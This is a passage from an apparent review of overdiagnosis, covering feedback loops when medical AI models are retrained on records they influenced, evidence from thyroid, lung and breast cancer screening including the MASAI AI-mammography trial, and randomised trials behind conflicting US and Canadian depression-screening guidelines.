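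Suppose the developer again aims for a specificity of 85%, but measures it against the records. The 14 no longer count as healthy, so flagging people like them no longer counts as an error, and the tool can flag 15% of the remaining healthy people as well. If the tool ranks people as it did before, and clinicians confirm a random share c of the healthy people it flags, then in the next group of 1,000:

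share of healthy people flagged = 0.15 + 0.85 × c × (share flagged last time)

Repeating this with new groups of patients, each with 50 true cases, gives the following results.

| Flagged healthy people whom clinicians confirm | Recorded cases, first round | Recorded cases once the loop settles | Healthy people flagged once it settles (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 66 | 156 |
| 50% | 121 | 174 | 248 |
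| 90% | 178 | 596 | 606 |
| 100% | 192 | 1,000 | 950 |

At one in ten, the loop adds about two cases to the original 14 and then stops. Recorded depression is still almost a third higher than it should be, but nearly all the increase comes from ordinary misdiagnosis in the first round. The number of cases keeps growing only if clinicians accept almost everything the tool flags. Other ways of retraining would give different figures, but in this version the clinicians' check matters much more than the retraining.

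Adam and colleagues simulated the extreme case in their 2020 paper. They trained models to predict death from the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, roughly 10% of whom died. They assumed that a doctor who believed a false prediction of death would switch the patient to palliative care, and that the patient would then die. The next round of training data therefore labelled that patient as a death, which made the false prediction look correct. They also assumed that a missed death could not change a label, since the patient would die anyway. After each update they reset the threshold to flag 20% of the patients labelled as survivors.

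When the simulated doctors trusted the model completely, the false positive rate on clean test data kept rising over successive updates. One model's AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while the threshold moved. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only 50% to 90% of the time. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case.

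The simulation does not apply directly to psychiatry. A doctor who wrongly expects a patient to die can change the label only by acting on that belief, whereas a doctor who wrongly accepts a flag for depression changes it just by recording the diagnosis. This makes psychiatry more vulnerable to this feedback, but nobody has shown that clinicians accept close to 100% of such flags.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), a later paper by the same group, connects the loop to the preference for sensitivity. On the intensive-care data, choosing the threshold with the best F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 cut the rate to 9%, and the model held up better over repeated updates. Each false positive can introduce a wrong label. The group also warns that a deteriorating model can look stable or even improved when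 its developers check it against records it has influenced.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a similar effect in image classifiers that were repeatedly retrained on a mixture of human labels and their own. Their bias towards labelling images as dogs grew faster when the models supplied 80% of the new labels than when they supplied 50%. Overall accuracy improved in both cases because the training set was growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

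In the one real hospital example here, feedback could narrow what a model flags rather than widen it. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses a model called CHARTwatch to warn staff when a patient on a medical ward may be about to deteriorate. If staff act in time, the patient stays well and the correct alert looks false in the record. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. Similarly, if a student flagged by a mental health tool gets help early and never becomes depressed, retraining may train the tool not to flag similar students.

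Retraining of either kind may still be uncommon. *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* reviewed 390 studies of medical AI and found that 9% mentioned any plan to update the model and only 2% of the models had reached production. But a category can widen without retraining. A young doctor who sees many mild cases recorded as depression may come to regard them as typical, and another company may train a new tool on that doctor's records.

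### How mild cases change the apparent results of treatment

Once mild cases enter a category, they change what doctors think they know about it. *Adverse effects of overdiagnosis on our understanding of disease* (Gram, Davies and Bell, 2025) is about this wider problem. Suppose a clinic treats 100 people with depression and 50 recover within six months. A screening tool then brings in 50 people with mild symptoms, 45 of whom would have recovered in that time without help. The clinic's recovery rate rises from 50% to 63%, though its treatment has not improved.

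*Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* makes the general point that overdiagnosis does harm while its effects look like benefits. In the clinic, the manager sees patient numbers rise and results improve, and might reasonably conclude that the tool should reach even more people. This second feedback loop operates through budgets and reputations instead of training data.

Dilution makes treatment look better in a clinic's own figures but weaker in a randomised trial. Suppose that only 40 of the original 100 patients would have recovered without treatment, so treatment helps 10 of the 100 and none of the mild group. Treatment would then raise recovery by 10 percentage points in a trial of the original patients, but by only about 7 points, from 57% to 63%, in a trial of the mixed group. Moynihan, Henry and Moons (2014) warn in *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and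 Overtreatment* that a positive average can hide many low-risk participants who gain nothing, like the mild patients here.

### When a behavioural marker replaces distress

The DSM's requirement of distress or impairment keeps many people with odd or quiet lives out of the category. A phone can record that someone goes out less, sleeps at strange hours and rarely calls anyone, but it does not measure distress directly, and a retired man who does all three may be content.

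If a tool flags a contented man from his movement data now, it has made a mistake that an interview would reveal. But the marker could gradually become the definition of the disorder. Researchers might first use movement data to predict interview results, then to track patients between interviews, and then skip the interviews because they are slow and expensive. An insurer or a guideline committee could eventually accept the marker as sufficient evidence. Flagging the contented man would then count as a correct diagnosis, and the tool's specificity would rise without any change to the software.

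Other branches of medicine have turned risk markers into reasons for treatment. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, report that professional societies in the late 1990s lowered the threshold for abnormal total cholesterol from 240 to 200 milligrams per decilitre, which made some 42 million more Americans eligible for treatment almost immediately. Vilhelmsson worries that psychiatry may likewise come to regard being at risk of an illness as an illness.

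Using a behavioural marker to diagnose depression in people who report no distress would not always be a mistake. Some depressed people deny feeling low, perhaps from shame or because they have forgotten what normal feels like, and a change in their behaviour may be the only clue. To justify this use, researchers would need to show that people who have the marker but report no distress do worse later, and that treatment helps them. Showing that the marker predicts a questionnaire score would not establish either point. The DSM still defines depression by symptoms and their effects, so this route to inflation remains hypothetical.

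### How fixed labels and stricter criteria could stop the loop

A developer can break the retraining loop by keeping the labels independent of the tool. In the practice of 1,000 patients, interviewers who did not know whom the tool had flagged would interview a random sample. They would label the 14 misdiagnosed patients as healthy, so the real specificity would stay at 85% after retraining. The 14 would still have a wrong diagnosis in their records until someone reviewed it.

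Interviewing everyone would cost too much, but a service can interview a few people. Kohrt and colleagues recommend giving a questionnaire to a large group and then interviewing a smaller selection, including some people who scored below the cut-off and had no diagnosis. Statistical weights then make the interview results represent the whole group. However, many services lack clinicians with the training and time to do the interviews.

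Some safeguards require fewer resources. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion of some randomly chosen patients before and after showing the prediction, to see how far the model influences the clinician's judgement. In their 2022 simulations on intensive-care data, the most effective fix they tried was to leave everyone the model had flagged out of the retraining data, although this also discards correct examples. More sophisticated methods for identifying the wrong labels did poorly, and on one credit-risk dataset they did no better than chance.

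Stricter criteria can also work against inflation. Kohrt and colleagues cite a study of 1,900 primary care patients in Nepal in which 14.5% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but only 5.6% met the DSM-style scoring rule. Software can apply either rule equally easily, but the DSM-style rule does not classify individual patients more accurately overall, so fewer positive results alone are not an improvement. A better program might also ask how long the symptoms have lasted, whether they interfere with work or family life, and whether the person has a thyroid problem. Van Oosterzee would also have models predict prognosis and response to treatment. A model that could identify people likely to recover without help might keep some of them out of the category.

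Training labels can also push towards fewer diagnoses. In a country where primary care misses most mental health conditions, a model trained on clinic records would learn from many ill people marked as healthy. Retraining it on those records would continue the underdiagnosis. Interviewing people chosen regardless of their records would correct these labels too, and the number of diagnoses should then rise.

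## Population data from cancer screening: how overdiagnosis was recognised

A surgeon who removes a small tumour never finds out what it would have done if left alone. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* notes that overdiagnosis happens to individuals but can be seen only across whole populations. Cancer researchers could see it because national registries count nearly every case and record its stage (how far the cancer has grown or spread).

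### More diagnoses without fewer deaths

Effective screening finds more cancers at an early stage, so fewer reach a late stage. In *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022) use this to identify overdiagnosis. If early-stage cases rise but late-stage cases do not fall, and the disease is not becoming more common, most of the extra cancers were never going to advance, and deaths will not fall much either.

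The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The government began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) drew attention to the rise in diagnoses that followed in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*, and The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* gives their figures. The rate of diagnosis rose 15-fold in about two decades, while the death rate stayed flat. About two thirds of patients had radical surgery and then needed thyroid hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 surgical patients, 11% were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and 2% with a paralysed vocal cord.

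Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients to see what kind of tumours doctors were finding. Between 1999 and 2008, thyroid cancer incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Tumours smaller than 2 centimetres made up 94.4% of the increase, and median tumour size fell from 18 to 8 millimetres.

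Stage at diagnosis fitted the signature of overdiagnosis less neatly. Cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body hardly increased, but those that had reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes accounted for 61.6% of the rise. Some researchers cite similar increases in larger and more advanced tumours in the United States as evidence that thyroid cancer really is becoming more common. Park and colleagues conclude instead that even a thyroid cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes can be harmless. This is plausible because diagnoses of such cancers rose so much without a rise in deaths, but it would make stage an imperfect guide to danger.

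Thyroid cancer incidence in Korea then fell as public concern about overdiagnosis grew. According to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, it dropped from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, and mortality did not change. A change in the causes of the cancer is unlikely to explain such a rapid rise and fall.

Diagnosing fewer thyroid cancers may have harmed some patients. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that patients diagnosed in 2013 died of thyroid cancer at a rate of 0.76 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Some increase was inevitable, because the patients who were no longer diagnosed were mostly those in no danger. But the fall in diagnoses, about 45%, would by itself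 have multiplied the death rate per patient by about 1.8, and the rate actually rose by a factor of 3.6. Short follow-up probably explains some of the rest, since people diagnosed in 2018 were followed for two years at most and the most aggressive cancers kill early. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors are now overlooking some high-risk patients. They also cite earlier studies in which thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling after 2014, which suggests that any such harm has been small so far.

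### Lung scans for women who do not smoke

In Taiwan, hospitals and the media promoted low-dose CT scans for lung cancer to women, fewer than 5% of whom smoke. Gao and colleagues used the national cancer registry to compare 2004 with 2018. Early-stage lung cancer in women rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000. Late-stage cancer went from 18.7 to 19.3, a difference that could be due to chance, and deaths fell from 17 to 16. They estimate that between 7,000 and 12,000 women were diagnosed with a cancer that would never have harmed them. Chest operations on women rose from about 800 to 8,000 a year.

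A real increase in lung cancer is an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected every stage and second-hand smoke and air pollution were both declining. The main weakness is that the registry does not show which women had a scan. *Impact of annual trend volume of low-dose computed tomography* partly fills this gap by linking one hospital's database of 4,971 lung cancers to its scanning records. The number of stage 0 cancers grew with the number of scans, while the number of stage 4 cancers stayed much the same.

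Five-year survival among women with lung cancer in Taiwan rose from 18% to 40%, arguably the highest in the world, and doctors there saw the screening programme as a triumph. Gao and colleagues calculate that the extra diagnoses could account for nearly all of the rise. The same dilution improved the depression clinic's recovery rate when mild cases arrived. Celebrities in Taiwan who believed that a scan had saved their lives then campaigned for more scanning.

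The same kind of scan had different results in American heavy smokers. *East–West Disparities in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a study of four US healthcare systems in which early-stage cancers increased, late-stage cancers decreased and the total did not rise significantly. Dangerous lung cancers are much less common in women who have never smoked than in heavy smokers, so harmless ones make up a larger share of the cancers that scans find in these women.

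### Why estimates for breast cancer disagree

Breast screening is a harder case because it does save lives. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, put the reduction in breast cancer deaths at about 20% to 30%, and report estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%. Allegretto, in *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, describes a study of more than 57,000 women in the British programme with a lower estimate, that 3.7% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed.

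Much of the disagreement comes from the method. Suppose 10,000 women have screening for ten years and then stop, and that without screening doctors would have diagnosed 30 breast cancers a year among them. Doctors diagnose 390 cancers during the screening years instead of 300, an excess of 90. Over the next ten years they diagnose 240 instead of 300, because screening had already found 60 of the later ones. The remaining excess of 30 is overdiagnosis.

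An excess-incidence study compares the number of cancers with the number expected without screening. Its answer depends on how long the researchers wait and what they divide by:

| Calculation | Apparent overdiagnosis |
|---|---|
| Excess when screening stops ÷ cancers expected in those ten years | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| Excess ten years later ÷ cancers expected in the screening years | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% |
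| Excess ten years later ÷ cancers expected over all 20 years | 30 ÷ 600 = 5% |
| Excess ten years later ÷ cancers found by screening (say 250) | 30 ÷ 250 = 12% |

The estimate in the top row was made too early, so it counts early diagnoses as unnecessary ones. The other three are correct but measure slightly different things. Even after a long follow-up, researchers have to guess how many cancers there would have been without screening, usually from earlier years or from places without a programme. If breast cancer was becoming more common anyway, they will overestimate the excess. Gao and colleagues used this approach for lung cancer in Taiwan and assumed that its true rate was stable.

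A lead-time study can estimate overdiagnosis without long follow-up. The lead time is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than symptoms would have. If it averages two years, ten years of screening will bring forward two years' worth of cancers, or 60, and the other 30 of the 90 extra cancers are overdiagnosis. The same data would imply 60 overdiagnosed cancers if the average lead time were one year, and none if it were three. But nobody can observe the lead time of a cancer that a surgeon has removed, so researchers infer it from a model of how tumours grow. A tumour that would take 25 years to cause symptoms is also hard to distinguish from one that never would, so a model that allows for very slow growth will tend to give a lower estimate of overdiagnosis.

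### Is the problem exaggerated?

Some doctors who screen for and treat cancer think overdiagnosis is a myth. *The myth of cancer overdiagnosis* (Grannis, 2026), by a thoracic surgeon, quotes the radiologist Daniel Kopans, who blames the "myth" on a few people who do not provide care for women with breast cancer. Grannis mainly argues from lead time: screening is meant to find cancers early, so incidence has to rise when a programme begins, and deaths should fall later. In the United States, deaths from breast, cervical, prostate, colon and lung cancer have fallen since 1990. Grannis also notes that Welch and other physicians suggested in 2007 that up to 80% of the lung cancers found by CT might be overdiagnosed, but the large American trial of lung screening then found only 1% more cancers in the CT group.

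The lead-time argument is a good reason to distrust the top row of the table, but it cannot explain the Taiwanese data. Gao and colleagues point out that CT finds lung cancer about two years early on average, so late-stage cases should have started to fall long before 2018. Falling deaths do not rule out overdiagnosis either, because a programme can save some people while needlessly treating others. Deaths also fall when fewer people smoke or treatment improves.

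The 1% figure carries more weight because it comes from a randomised trial. However, the participants were heavy smokers, and doctors took biopsies of small nodules only if they grew, a precaution that ordinary hospitals may not follow. The comparison group also had chest X-rays, which can themselves cause some overdiagnosis. MDedge's *Untargeted CT scans leads to overdiagnoses in lung cancer* cites a Danish trial, also in current and former smokers, where a later analysis estimated that 67.2% of the cancers found by CT were overdiagnosed. Some early estimates were too confident, as critics say, but the thyroid and Taiwanese figures are too lopsided to dismiss.

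### Randomised evidence on AI-supported mammography

AI could make overdiagnosis worse by finding smaller abnormalities. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* quotes a warning from Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch that algorithms may read early cancers more consistently without better identifying which ones are dangerous.

The best test so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or below, and two read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography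 screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 | +83 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | +7 |
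| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 | +76 |
| – invasive | 270 | 217 | +53 |
| – in situ | 68 | 45 | +23 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | −11 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 | +65 |

In the MASAI trial, AI support found 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial shows that AI can help find more cancers with almost no increase in false positives. Wang and colleagues cite a Japanese trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography led to about two more cancers found and 37 more false positives per 1,000 women. At that rate, MASAI's AI group would have had nearly 2,000 extra false positives instead of seven.

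It is less clear whether AI support caused overdiagnosis. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows only that AI support was not much worse on this measure. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so the AI group had 65 more women with a cancer diagnosis. Some of this difference may be chance, some will be cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, and the rest is overdiagnosis. The number of cancers in later screening rounds would help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because each cancer found early should mean one fewer later.

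The type of cancer gives some indication of whether it was overdiagnosed. An in situ cancer has not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and may never do so. None of the 23 extra in situ cancers was a low-grade ductal cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 were high-grade. A 2026 expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reads the results as suggesting a benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. That conclusion seems premature, because Hernström and colleagues report that 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grow slowly, although 10 were of the aggressive triple-negative type.

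The rise in sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed, because overdiagnosed cancers also count as correct detections. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would reduce the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%. This would still be higher than the standard group's sensitivity, but the improvement would be half as large.

Radiologists did much to keep false positives down. The software classed 7.2% of the women as high-risk, but the radiologists recalled only 2.1% of all the women. They were told to recall anyone in roughly the top 1% unless the flag was obviously wrong, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the women in that top group. They also had to read each mammogram before switching on the software's marks, which may have protected their own judgement.

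Software alone may do less well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the British programme. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%, which means about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. When the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, its scores had shifted and the threshold needed resetting.

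AI can also limit the use of a more sensitive test. Wang and colleagues report that offering MRI to women with extremely dense breasts halved interval cancers but gave about 80 false positives per 1,000 scans. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, only women whom AI rated as high risk after a clear mammogram were candidates for MRI. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower among those who had the scan. England has begun a larger trial of AI-supported screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

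### How far the comparison with psychiatry holds

According to MDedge, Daniel Capurro, who co-wrote an editorial on the Taiwanese study, thinks machine learning applied to smartphone data might detect mood disorders before they become clinically significant, which could allow earlier help but could also lead to overdiagnosis.

Someone who meets the criteria for depression on the day of the interview counts as a true positive, even if the depression would have lifted without help in a few weeks. An accuracy study therefore cannot detect overdiagnosis of depression, just as MASAI's sensitivity figure could not detect it in breast cancer. The contrast between Taiwanese women and American smokers is another reason for caution when a developer tests a phone tool on people at high risk and then offers it to everyone. An app, like a $30 neck scan, can be cheap for the user and the seller while someone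 else pays for the follow-up.

MASAI's low rate of false positives is a less reliable guide to mental health screening, because a GP following up a depression flag has no image or biopsy to check it against. A biopsy is a better standard than any psychiatry has, although the Lown Institute notes that pathologists often disagree about whether a small abnormality is cancer. The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings, but a GP with 15 minutes may not do the same.

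The signature of overdiagnosis in cancer, a rise in early-stage diagnoses with no fall in late-stage ones, is the part of this evidence that applies least well to depression. It depends on cancer moving from early to late stages, and mild depression is not an early stage of severe depression in the same way. Many people with mild symptoms never get worse, and some become severely ill within weeks, before any screening would have reached them. If mild diagnoses rose and severe ones did not fall, the extra diagnoses might be useless, or they might be helping people who were unhappy but would never have become severely ill. Relieving their symptoms would be a benefit even if it prevented nothing worse, whereas removing a harmless tumour brings no such benefit.

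Mortality data are of little help in detecting psychiatric overdiagnosis. Suicide is rare and has many causes besides undiagnosed illness, so a flat suicide rate would be weak evidence that new diagnoses were unnecessary. Detecting overdiagnosis from population data would require tracking distress and daily functioning, which no registry records as thoroughly as cancer registries record stage.

Possible overdiagnosis is easier to study directly in psychiatry than in cancer screening. Doctors seldom leave a cancer untreated to see what happens, but they can reasonably ask someone with mild symptoms and no sign of danger to come back in a month. Researchers can then count how many people recover without treatment and might otherwise have been overdiagnosed. Recovery does not prove that a diagnosis would have been useless, because depression often returns and a person who knows what it is may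 seek help sooner the next time.

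## Randomised trials of depression screening

A randomised trial can show whether finding depression earlier helps people who might have recovered anyway. Researchers randomly assign people to screening or no screening and compare their health months later. If screening mainly finds depression that would have gone away without help, the screened group will receive more diagnoses but feel no better than the unscreened group.

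### What a fair test requires

Thombs and colleagues argue that researchers must randomise people before screening anyone. If they randomise only people who have already tested positive, they learn whether acting on a positive result helps, but not how a screening programme affects everyone who takes part, including the ill people whom the test misses.

Researchers also need to leave out people whose doctors already know they are depressed, since screening cannot discover them. A 1999 American trial included such patients, and only 11 of its 41 depression diagnoses were new.

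Finally, both groups need access to the same treatment. Suppose each group contains 100 depressed mothers. Nurses would recognise 50 of them without a questionnaire, and the questionnaire finds another 30. Counselling helps 40% of the mothers who get it. If both groups can have counselling, it helps 32 mothers in the screened group and 20 in the other, so screening has helped 12. If only the screened group can have it, the difference is 32, but 20 of that comes from unequal access to counselling rather than from the questionnaire.

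Thombs and colleagues object to trials that combine screening with treatment in this way. A 2008 review pooled five trials of programmes that included screening and found no effect on symptoms, but only one of the five had properly separated screening from treatment. Thombs and colleagues added four later trials to that one. Of these five, three found no difference in mental health, one had some results that favoured screening, and one had some results that were worse for the screened group. None was a large, well-run trial in ordinary general practice patients.

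### Why the American and Canadian task forces disagree

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors on preventive care, recommends screening all adults for depression. *Depression and Suicide Risk Screening*, the evidence review by O'Connor, Perdue and colleagues for the panel's 2023 recommendation, covered 17 trials. Eight of them, with 10,244 people, reported how many participants had depression or significant symptoms about six months later. The pooled odds ratio was 0.60, which means that if 20% of an unscreened group were depressed at that point, about 13% of a screened group would be.

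| Participants | Trials | People | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mothers | 5 | 9,202 | 0.54 (0.40 to 0.73) |
| Pregnant women | 1 | 618 | 0.80 (0.48 to 1.35) |
| General adults | 1 | 218 | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.21) |
| Older adults | 1 | 206 | 0.70 (0.38 to 1.26) |
| All | 8 | 10,244 | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.73) |

Every row points towards a benefit, but new mothers make up 90% of the people and are the only group with a statistically clear result. The evidence on general adults is stronger for recovery. In three trials with 1,396 adults who had symptoms at the start, screening programmes raised the odds of remission by about 50%. The confidence interval, 41% to 63%, is implausibly narrow for so few people, probably because the three results happened to agree. A more realistic interval would probably still favour screening. Average symptom scores did not clearly improve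 across the nine trials that reported them.

Only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened comparison group. In the other 13, everyone filled in the questionnaire, but only one group's clinicians saw the results. Most programmes also added something else, such as staff training or help with referrals, and O'Connor and colleagues accept that this makes the effect of screening alone hard to isolate. *Universal Depression Screening Leads to Unnecessary Harm*, written by a trainee family doctor for Sensible Medicine, examines the three trials with statistically significant results. All three involved new mothers. In one, only the screened group got weekly counselling at home. In another, the two groups received different support, and some of the "unscreened" mothers had filled in a screening questionnaire. The Canadian panel also used the third trial, which took place in Hong Kong.

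The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (October 2025) recommends against giving all adults a depression questionnaire with a cut-off score. The advice covers people at higher risk, but not those who have a history of depression or whose doctor already suspects it. The task force wants clinicians to ask patients how they are and watch for symptoms instead. It accepted only trials that isolated the effect of screening, and three qualified. One found little or no effect, and the results of the other two were very uncertain.

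The task force calls this a strong recommendation even though the evidence is very low-certainty. It reasons that screening would certainly use up scarce staff time, while nobody has demonstrated a benefit.

*American Family Physician* published editorials for and against depression screening in July 2026. James Stevermer, who was then a member of the US task force, co-wrote the case for screening. Eddy Lang, who co-wrote the case against, is also the first author of the Canadian guideline, *Recommendation on screening adults for depression using a screening tool* (Lang, Gray, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025).

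Stevermer and Cronk (2026) argue that the Canadian criteria excluded useful evidence. Trials that withhold screening results from some clinicians test whether giving clinicians the results helps, which they consider only slightly different from testing whether screening helps. They also cite indirect evidence that the questionnaires are reasonably accurate and that treatment works. O'Connor and colleagues report that psychological treatment reduces symptoms by about 0.4 standard deviations among primary care patients. The weakness in this indirect evidence, as Stevermer and Cronk acknowledge, is that most treatment trials were not limited to patients found by screening, who may be less severely ill than other patients.

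Screening could also reach many people, since primary care fails to recognise or misidentifies up to 60% of people with major depression, according to the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline. Asking everyone may also be fairer. O'Connor and colleagues cite a large health system where Black patients were screened at a different rate from other English-speaking patients until routine screening closed the gap. The Canadian alternative depends on patients opening up. One physician who rated the guideline commented that patients often do so only with a doctor they know very well, and that fewer people now see the same doctor each time.

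Agarwal and Lang argue that the bundled trials show that better treatment systems help depressed patients, but not that a questionnaire adds anything to attentive care. They also point out that family doctors already lack the time to deliver all the preventive and chronic care that guidelines recommend. However, they somewhat overstate the weakness of the evidence by rating all three Canadian trials as very low certainty, since the task force itself rates one of them as moderate.

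Neither panel has a representative set of patients. The US reviewers left out two of the Canadian trials because people with heart disease or osteoarthritis are not typical of primary care, yet new mothers dominate the main US estimate. The care a health service plans to provide is a better guide to which panel's findings apply. A clinic has some reason to expect a benefit if it introduces a questionnaire together with trained nurses and counselling. Releasing a screening app and leaving the follow-up to existing doctors, as a company might, is much closer to what the Canadian panel tried to assess.

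Countries also disagree about screening for conditions other than depression. *Consistency and sources of divergence in recommendations on screening with questionnaires* compared national advice in 2016 on questionnaires for a range of health problems. Britain's committee recommended against screening in all eight of its statements, and Canada's did so in all three. The American panel recommended screening in four cases and found too little evidence to decide in seven.

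### The three trials behind the Canadian guideline

The trial with the moderate rating enrolled 1,500 Americans with no known history of depression who had had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) in the previous 2 to 12 months. One group had no screening. Another filled in the PHQ-8, and the researchers told the patients' doctors about scores of 10 or more. Thombs and colleagues calculate that after 18 months the two groups' depression scores differed by 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.15 better to 0.10 worse for the screened group. Quality of life changed by the same amount in both groups, and possible side effects of antidepressants, such as bleeding and stomach upsets, were about equally common.

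A third group received screening and free treatment but did no better than the group that received screening alone. This is some evidence against extra treatment being the reason for all the good results in the American review. One possible explanation is that too few patients in the third group were depressed for treatment to affect the group's average.

Some doctors who oppose screening everyone would still screen people at high risk. *The value of screening in patient populations with high prevalence* agrees with Thombs and colleagues that evidence does not support routine screening by family doctors, but notes that British guidelines from the 1990s recommended screening groups such as people with disabling physical illness. A higher prevalence would raise the PPV. The heart trial is the most direct test here of screening high-risk patients, and it did not support the practice, although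 about half the patients the researchers approached declined to take part. According to *Depression Following Acute Coronary Syndrome*, the American Heart Association recommends regular screening of patients with coronary heart disease.

The second trial involved people aged 45 or over who saw a GP about osteoarthritis at 44 British general practices. In about half of the practices, an on-screen template prompted the GP to ask two questions about depression, two about anxiety and one about pain. In the others, it prompted only the pain question. A year later, depression scores were 0.10 standard deviations worse in the screening practices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been larger at six months, but it was not significant once the researchers accounted for the tendency of patients at the same practice to be similar.

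That trial is weak evidence about patients because fewer than a quarter of those eligible ended up in the analysis. It is more useful as evidence about doctors. According to Thombs and colleagues' figures, GPs dismissed the template for 2,198 of the 5,912 eligible patients (37%), which is relevant to developers who expect clinicians to act on a prompt.

In the Hong Kong trial, nurses assessed 462 mothers of two-month-old babies. Half also completed the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-item questionnaire. Staff identified 73 of the 231 screened mothers and 14 of the other 231 as possibly depressed, and offered them counselling or psychiatric care. Four months later, the screened mothers were 36% less likely than the others to score 10 or more on the scale.

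This is the only trial that both task forces used, and it has serious problems. The researchers had registered a measure of general mental health as their main outcome, and it showed no significant difference. In the published article they replaced it with the depression score, which did show a significant difference. Thombs and colleagues also calculate that the benefit for each extra mother counselled was six or seven times what similar counselling usually achieves.

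Nobody interviewed the 73 mothers to confirm that they were depressed. In Hong Kong, clinical interviews confirm depression in only about 44% of mothers who score above the cut-off, so many of the 73 were probably false positives. If the reported benefit is real, the mothers as a group were still better off.

### A trial in the British armed forces

*Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, by Rona, Burdett and colleagues, reports the largest trial, which involved 10,190 soldiers and marines who had recently returned from Afghanistan. The researchers randomised 434 platoons from 2011 to 2013 and asked everyone to complete a laptop questionnaire about post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and drinking. In 274 platoons, the software then offered advice based on the answers: see a medical officer, see a welfare officer, or seek no help. In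 the other 160, it gave everyone the same general advice.

This was a simple form of automated triage that favoured sensitivity. The researchers set a low threshold for post-traumatic stress so that they would miss fewer cases, and sent people with intermediate scores to a welfare officer instead of a doctor.

After 10 to 24 months, the odds ratio for depression or anxiety was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.16). The results for post-traumatic stress and alcohol misuse were similar. The tailored advice did not lead more people to seek help or take antidepressants. About a third of the screening group chose not to see their advice, but more than 80% of those with post-traumatic stress, depression or anxiety looked at it. Even those who saw a recommendation to get help sought it no more often than the comparison group.

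Both groups filled in the questionnaire, so any benefit from answering it would have reached both, and the trial tested only the effect of the advice. About 38% of the personnel did not complete the follow-up, though the proportion was almost the same in each group.

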